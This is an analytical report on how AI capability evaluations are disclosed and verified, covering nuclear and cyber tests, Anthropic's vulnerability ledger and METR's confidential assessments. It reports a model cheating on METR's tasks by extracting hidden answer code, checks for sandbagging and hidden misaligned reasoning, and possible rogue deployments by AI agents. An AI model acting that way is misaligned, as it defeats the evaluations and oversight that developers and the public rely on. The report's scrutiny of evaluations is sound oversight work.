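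A mid-November copy of NIST's AI news list shows no model evaluation after Kimi K3, but this is weak evidence on its own because the list also omits GLM-5.2. Saying that CAISSI "stopped publishing" is also a little too broad, because it has issued guidance on handling incidents and worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tested about 30 models on it, and the best got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

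The public knows even less about the classified cyber tests. The White House finalised the voluntary framework for them in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and records that Protect Democracy later obtained revealed only part of it.

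### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. It first tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computer environment to find out whether the model could help someone with nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 covers this work only briefly. Anthropic does not run its own nuclear evaluations. The NNSA gives it high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic knows roughly how its model did but probably not which answers worried the testers. Anthropic does not publish the results.

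Anthropic withholds favourable and unfavourable results alike, so a result is equally likely to be missing whether the model is dangerous or safe. Its absence should not change a reader's estimate of how dangerous the model is.

The collaboration produced one public set of figures. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. It caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms. The test data were a few hundred synthetic prompts, so Anthropic did not have to give its users' conversations to the government.

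These figures measure a safeguard, not Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. A developer could build the same classifier for a model that knew very little about them.

These figures also don't measure how well the classifier would work in ordinary use. If the 96% and the 94.8% come from the same prompts, about three-quarters of those prompts were harmful. Only a tiny share of real traffic is harmful, so false alarms matter much more there.

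Suppose 100 in a million conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. The synthetic test cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. If it contained 100 harmless prompts, zero false alarms would give a Wilson interval of 0% to 3.7%.

Anthropic said that early data from real conversations looked good, but did not say how often the classifier flagged conversations wrongly. It also reported that the classifier had wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic could publish the number of flags and the share that its reviewers confirmed without revealing anything about weapons.

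### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that developers could not game the tests, and would publish selected results without commercial or national security secrets. Its most recent major report suggests that this policy allows it to publish a lot of detail.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra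 in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 76% to 100%.

According to the abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, one of Windows' main protections was off, and few real companies run everything on their own premises.

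UK AISI also admitted that an error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold in it, but not that they can get in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

UK AISI describes its results as a minimum, writing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On the British probability scale, "likely" means 55–75%, but readers can't tell whether UK AISI meant it that way. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models posed a threat to some real networks. "Perhaps likely" isn't on the scale, and the "perhaps" could mean a lower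 probability or less confidence in the estimate.

### Are classified tests more reliable?

The best argument for classified tests is that the evaluators know the real threat, which makes their tests a better proxy for it. An outsider can write a quiz on nuclear physics, but only a weapons designer knows which steps have stopped real programmes and whether a fluent answer from the model would fail in practice. Officials also have intelligence on hostile states that outside testers lack.

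It does much less to prevent ordinary mistakes such as a broken tool, a wrong answer key or a badly chosen threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's order the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq had access to the secret sources and still got the main judgements wrong.

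Secrecy reduces the number of reviewers, but this may matter less than it seems. If each of $k$ reviewers independently has a probability $q$ of noticing an error, the probability that all of them miss it is

$$(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a cleared expert has a 30% chance of noticing an error and an outside reader has a 2% chance. If they judged independently, ten cleared experts would all miss it about 3% of the time, and 200 outside readers about 2% of the time. But people in one agency tend to share training and assumptions, and if the ten experts catch no more errors than two independent ones would, they miss the error 49% of the time. Outsiders can share blind spots too, though probably fewer. Adding reviewers from another organisation is therefore more important for a classified test than enlarging the team.

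Zero Energy supports both sides. A specialist company and a government agency helped with the network and its design, but the set-up still contained an error that changed what the result meant. UK AISI also knew the field well enough to build the test, yet wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On the other hand, UK AISI itself disclosed the error and published the details, so companies can now read the result as a warning about attackers who already have a foothold. If officials had heard only "solved", they would probably have thought the models could break in from outside.

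The argument for classified tests is convincing for nuclear weapons, because nobody without a clearance could grade the answers, but it is weaker for cybersecurity. The NCSC contributed its expertise to Zero Energy, and UK AISI could still publish the number of runs, the costs and the flaws. The NSA may need to hide its threshold and its test networks, but that doesn't explain why the whole framework has to stay secret.

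The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The proposal would add reviewers without declassifying anything, and the agencies would still make the final decision. However, the centres would not be fully independent, because they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

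A foreign institute would be more independent if it could get access to the models. UK AISI disclosed in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since confirmed that UK AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name all of them.

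## Software vulnerabilities that cannot yet be disclosed

A software flaw can be disclosed once the software's users have a fix, while nuclear weapons information may have to stay secret for decades. Claims about a model's hacking ability are therefore easier to check than claims about its nuclear knowledge, if readers can wait and the developer leaves a record to check them against.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. By convention, whoever finds one tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them about 90 days to release a fix (a patch), and then publishes the details.

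On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a programme that let selected companies use the model to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. The same day, a team at Anthropic published the technical details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), which reported that over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet.

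The 99% figure explains why Anthropic withheld the details, but it doesn't indicate how serious the flaws were. It also meant that readers could examine only a handful of examples, all picked by Anthropic.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic published hash commitments for some of the flaws it could not describe, so that readers could check its claims later. A commitment works as follows:

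1. Anthropic writes a document that describes the flaw.
2. It runs the document through a hash function, a public algorithm that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string.
3. It publishes the string (the hash) and keeps the document private.
4. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, it publishes the document.
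5. Anyone can run that document through the same function and compare the result with the hash from step 3.

If $H$ is the hash function, $d$ the original document and $d'$ the one that Anthropic publishes later, readers check whether $H(d')=H(d)$.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, so attackers learn nothing from the hash unless the document is short enough to guess. If the document contained only the words "critical flaw in OpenSSL", a reader who suspected this could hash the same words and see a match. Long technical reports are too hard to guess in this way.

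Anthropic can't replace the document with another one either. Its April hashes are 224 bits long, so preparing two different documents with the same hash would take about $2^{112}$, or $5\times10^{33}$, attempts. A computer that made $10^{21}$ attempts a second would need about 165,000 years.

A match therefore proves that the document existed, in exactly that form, by the date the hash became public, but not that its contents are correct. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files behind their hashes "could be empty", and a report that exaggerates a flaw's severity will pass the check as easily as an accurate one.

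A match also does not prove that the flaw was new. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that maintainers had patched 18 of the findings Anthropic had revealed by September before Anthropic reported them.

Hashes also can't show how many flaws exist, or that the developer will reveal every document. A dishonest developer could commit to 100 guesses and reveal only the five that were right. The best protection is a complete public list of commitments, because readers can then count the ones whose documents were never revealed. Anthropic has kept such a list since May, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company will never remove a hash. However, Anthropic marks some entries as withdrawn and doesn't have to reveal the documents behind them.

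The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date when Anthropic computed the hash. Readers who want proof need the date when someone outside the company first saved a copy of the entry.

In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that were past the 90-day window and still undisclosed. Anthropic had not necessarily violated its policy, which allows extensions and a 45-day wait after a patch. These exceptions make it hard for outsiders to tell when a disclosure is overdue.

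### From 198 reports to "thousands"

In April, Anthropic had far more findings than people to check them. Professional reviewers had examined 198 reports. Their severity rating (low, medium, high or critical) matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

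The Wilson formula used for test scores gives a 95% interval of 84% to 93% for 89% of the 198 reports, and 95% to 99% for 98% of them. These intervals would be narrow enough to support an extrapolation if the 198 were a random sample, but Anthropic sent its highest-severity bugs to the reviewers first. Those bugs may have been unusually clear cases. Reviewing a thousand more reports chosen in the same way would have narrowed the intervals without making them more relevant to the rest.

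On 22 May, Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Among the real flaws alone, 69% kept a high or critical rating. Keeping such a rating is a looser test than exact agreement on severity, yet the model did much worse on it than readers would have expected from the April figures.

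Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws. Sampling error would put the total between about 3,700 and 4,000, but that range again assumes that the reviewed findings were typical. Without that assumption, the 4,450 unassessed findings could all be severe or all be worthless, and the true number $N$ could be anywhere in the range

$$1{,}094\;\le\;N\;\le\;1{,}094+4{,}450=5{,}544$$

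The claim of "thousands" of severe flaws is still reasonable. If 20% of the unassessed findings were severe, which is a third of the rate among the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,000. In April, however, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, when people had checked only 198 reports.

By November, Anthropic could compare the model's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 findings:

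| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Overall agreement is 88.0%, almost the same as in April's small sample, but most of the ratings behind that figure are "high". The firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's "critical" ratings, and they rated 189 findings critical, compared with Claude's 302. This disagreement alone probably made the April projection of over a thousand critical flaws too high.

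The November comparison also has a selection problem, because it covers only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the severe ones first. A finding that Claude rated high and a firm downgraded to low is therefore less likely to be in the table. In the November table, 96% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical stayed in that range, compared with 69% of the real flaws in May. The selection problem probably explains much of this difference.

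### What the dashboard figures support

Anthropic (2026) tracks findings from Mythos Preview and its other models on a public dashboard. As of 21 November 2026, the latest edition was dated 2 November. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
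| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | The models suspected this many flaws |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | People have checked 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | The firms could reproduce the flaw |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Someone able to fix the flaw knows about it |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
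| Patched | 97 | 629 | The maintainers changed their code |

The patches are the best evidence in the table, because maintainers have no reason to favor Anthropic and anyone can inspect a change to open-source code. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure than its confirmation rate, though a slow one. A patch doesn't show that the flaw was severe, since maintainers fix minor bugs too.

The 94.2% applies to the findings the firms reviewed. It includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because an attacker could hardly reach them. Echo, a software security company quoted by Help Net Security, warned in September that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample of the candidates. The rate among the other 31,590 could be considerably worse.

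The stages in the table also don't nest neatly, because an outside firm had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, and it warns that these may contain false positives. So readers can't multiply 5,087 by 94.2% to work out how many of the reported flaws are real.

The well-known data-transfer tool curl gives one example of how unreviewed reports can turn out. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he had gone through 34 of them by 6 November, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirming six, all of low severity. He had not yet decided on the other nine. The six confirmed reports are 24% of the 25 he had decided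 on, far below 94.2%. Curl is only one project, and people have searched its code for flaws for many years, so the rate elsewhere may well be higher.

In November, the ledger listed 7,349 documents to which Anthropic had committed, a number sometimes mistaken for a count of flaws. About 1,650 entries were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn, together 28% of the ledger. Infosecurity Magazine described the remaining 5,276 as "validated", but they include reports that no outside firm has checked.

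### The critics' case

The most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. He accepts that AI is good at finding them, but thinks Anthropic's evidence doesn't match its launch claims. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he points out that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September.

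That comparison is too harsh, because the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Presumably Anthropic marks some flaws as fixed in the ledger only after their disclosure windows close, but a public explanation of the difference would help.

Garrity is right that fixes are scarce. Maintainers have patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic explained that most of its reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches released without a public notice, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, recency was a weaker explanation for unpatched flaws from the early reports, but Anthropic had sent more than two-thirds of its reports since May.

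Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates, from two in September to well over 1,600, is therefore evidence of double counting. Garrity takes it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic counts flaws that were already known as withdrawn, not as duplicates. In November, Anthropic corrected the double counting by lowering three of its totals, which means that anyone who had quoted the October totals had quoted figures that were too high.

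His best point is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Temporal Server that Claude rated critical and the maintainers rated low, because an attacker would already need a privileged credential to use it. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. This explains the gap, but a count of severe flaws based on Claude's ratings will still usually be too high.

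In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it a big problem that Anthropic won't release details and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic answers that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk.

This is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but not statistics about the candidates as a whole. Anthropic could draw 400 of the unreviewed candidates at random, have the firms assess them, and publish the share that were real and the share that were severe. The margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points, and the sample would add 6% to the number of candidates the firms have already reviewed. An attacker would learn nothing useful, and readers would no longer have to guess how typical the reviewed findings are.

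Anthropic's newest claim is much larger and harder to check. In October, it said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that the true impact was probably at least five times higher. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Those partners may well have verified their findings carefully, but the fivefold estimate depends on how similar the other partners are to them. Companies that had found many vulnerabilities may have been more likely to reply.

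### Tests of whether the model can attack

A long list of flaws doesn't show that a model can use them. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could do so by giving it known crashes in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The model produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, in 181 of 250 attempts, while the older Opus 4.6 produced two in its own trials. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

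*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the polemical security blog flyingpenguin, cites a passage in the system card showing that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. An interval computed from 250 attempts would run from 67% to 78%, but it would be useless for predicting how the model does on other bugs, because nearly all the attempts repeated the same two successes. The blog could make this criticism because Anthropic published both figures.

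The best independent evidence from April comes from UK AISI, which later ran the Zero Energy tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

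The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 10 is 11% to 60%. The institute can therefore be confident that the model sometimes succeeds in this simulation, but it cannot tell whether the model succeeds one time in nine or more than half the time.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. But they limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the model's results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

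Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The caution was justified, since Anthropic reports that the institute had seen the model complete both simulations by late May.

The institute concluded from the first results that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access. In July it used nearly the same words for Kimi K3, which had finished only 1 of 10 attempts, so readers need the numbers to judge how reliable the ability is. The test does not check Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities. It does support the broader claim that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in attacking networks, and the testers had no product to sell.

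### OpenAI's wording on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to describe GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability without a large set of software flaws that maintainers would eventually confirm. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the Critical level. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model at that level.

OpenAI announced a precaution in August but reported a positive finding in September, and that finding could be wrong. Using the headline "OpenAI says Astra may be critically dangerous" for both statements would obscure the change.

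OpenAI earlier kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model had not carried out end-to-end attacks autonomously. By rating Astra Critical, OpenAI implied that Astra had, so readers can infer roughly what the finding means. OpenAI's published evidence is the cybersecurity chapter of Astra's system card. OpenAI reasonably limits who can repeat the tests described there, but those limits have no natural end date, unlike the secrecy around a software flaw.

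The closest outside check came three months later with UK AISI's Zero Energy results. Astra succeeded in every completed run (a Wilson interval of 74% to 100%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, which is consistent with OpenAI's classification of the two models on opposite sides of its threshold. This supports the September verdict fairly well, although the error in the network's set-up gave the models a foothold that a real attacker would first have to gain.

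## Outside assessors working under confidentiality agreements

UK AISI, a government institute, tested Astra. Private organisations such as METR and SecureBio do much of the other outside testing, and they sign confidentiality agreements to get access to unreleased models and internal documents. They know more than they can publish, so readers have to judge both how good their work is and how free they are to report it.

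Developers have their own reasons to give these organisations access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) expects outside assessments to build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. How far the assessments achieve this depends on what the assessor sees and whether it can publish an unwelcome conclusion.

### What assessors get to see

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues divide access into what assessors can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels:

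| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, answers and written-out reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities of the model's words | Also activations and gradients |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

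Fine-tuning means training the model further on the assessor's own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and gradients show how its output would change if its weights changed slightly. Assessors can use activations and gradients to look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.

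Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation, so a developer could offer less access and argue that it had complied.

Outside assessors can get even less access than AL1. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside assessor that has had AL3 access to the inner workings of a closed model, but they think developers could offer AL2 today.

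Assessors with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous capability, and with more time they can also find bugs that make a model look better than it is. The main drawback is security, since even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Attackers can also target assessors. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and used up substantial credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR treated both incidents as near misses.

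### What assessors may say

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies it:

- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will get and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was insufficient, it tells readers.
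- **Money.** It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Its public reports state whether it received any.
- **Control.** It chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results.
- **Redaction.** It withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

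SecureBio also goes beyond the standard. It regularly checks for contamination by comparing a model's scores on held-out tasks with its scores on the rest. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't target individual tasks.

Readers have only SecureBio's word that it follows these rules. The rule on redactions still helps them, because an assessor that must say whether the missing text matters can't mislead them just by keeping quiet.

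METR strictly limits what its staff may say outside official reports. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff must base their comments about developers on public information. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because listeners could work out by elimination what they do have access to.

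These rules protect METR's access, but they also stop its employees from saying in conversation that a company's public claim is misleading, even when they know it is. Readers therefore can't infer anything from the silence of individual staff and have to rely on the official reports.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It concluded that models like GPT-5, even with some further development, were unlikely to accelerate AI research dangerously or to keep themselves running outside human control. METR relied on its own tests, the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked, and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

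METR needed the checklist because an outsider can't rule out every explanation for a low score. The developer might have trained the model in a way that hid its abilities, or might have better tools in-house.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

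In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no direct training pressure taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason why its reasoning would be harder to follow than METR assumed |
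| METR's results matched what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people had some oversight of any security-critical work |
| METR's forecast rested on reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

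METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, though it could test some indirectly. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. It also tried two other sets of software tools, which seemed to work worse than its own. But an outsider with only this sort of access can't find out how OpenAI trained the model or what work it gives the model internally.

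A single wrong answer from OpenAI could have undermined METR's result. If OpenAI had withheld a technique as effective as the scaffolding that greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score, METR's estimate would have been much too low, and METR would probably not have noticed.

The wording of the answers also matters, because OpenAI could truthfully deny knowing of evidence that "directly" contradicted METR's results even if it had evidence that cast doubt on them indirectly. Readers of the GPT-5 report therefore lose more from the redaction of the checklist's wording than from the missing extracts of reasoning.

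METR's forecast also depended on when OpenAI first had a sufficiently capable model in-house, which readers can't see. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model in-house 60 days before the release, which raises the projection. The worst-case projection was 13 hours 25 minutes.

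METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and judged even that too low for the catastrophes it was considering. It had chosen the 60 days on its own, and confidential information from OpenAI later made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can follow the reasoning as far as 13 hours 25 minutes, but they have to trust METR's judgment that 20 hours was cautious enough.

METR was also short of time. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the results, and it collected its main data after that. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The whole evaluation took two weeks, about half the 20 working days in the EU Code.

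### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. This time METR couldn't get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

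By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
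| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The figures vary so much because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A logistic curve of this kind has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes $k$ about 0.82.

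Suppose a stronger model with the same $k$ succeeds in 90% of its attempts at 10-hour tasks. Its horizon is then about 145 hours. At 95%, the horizon is about 360 hours. If the model made 40 attempts, two more successes would account for this difference, and both horizons would be far longer than any task it had tried. A few disputed successes on the longest tasks can therefore change the result greatly. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

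METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

This argument is weaker than the one from November, when METR could say that even a cautious upper limit of 20 hours was too low for catastrophe. By June, the interval around even its lowest estimate extended to 40 hours, so METR had to rely on a general judgement. The trend is reasonable evidence, since capabilities have improved fairly smoothly, but it can't reveal a sudden break. The other scores came from the company under assessment.

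The conclusion is probably right anyway, because fully automating AI research is a very high bar. METR also deserves credit for publishing all three figures. It could have reported only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, and few readers would have suspected anything was missing.

As in November, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

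### The Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under different terms. The report covers the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not the public had access to them.

Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and supervised AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and had no right to approve it, but METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

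METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The report opens with a statement from METR that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything "important to our conclusions". METR itself judged what was important. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not flag each removal.

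METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These omissions matter little to a reader interested in the risk from the industry as a whole, but they make it much harder to tell which of the four companies is the most careless.

Any company could also leave the project silently before approving the release of its information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report, so they can infer little from a company's absence, as with developers who publish no test results. The option may have affected the report even if nobody used it, because a company that can leave has leverage in arguments over redactions. METR acknowledges that it offered this option and was reluctant to contest redactions partly because it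 needed good relations with the companies.

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says the project let the organisation limit the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". This describes the evidence fairly, since METR had never had such wide access. The caveats about accountability still apply, and METR lists them in the report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR also did a different kind of work for Anthropic, judging whether the evidence supported the company's own argument about a model. This work began with a pilot review on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report (METR, 2025).

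In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage human work. Anthropic judged the risk that the model's actions would substantially enable a catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible". The public version of the report had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's objections.

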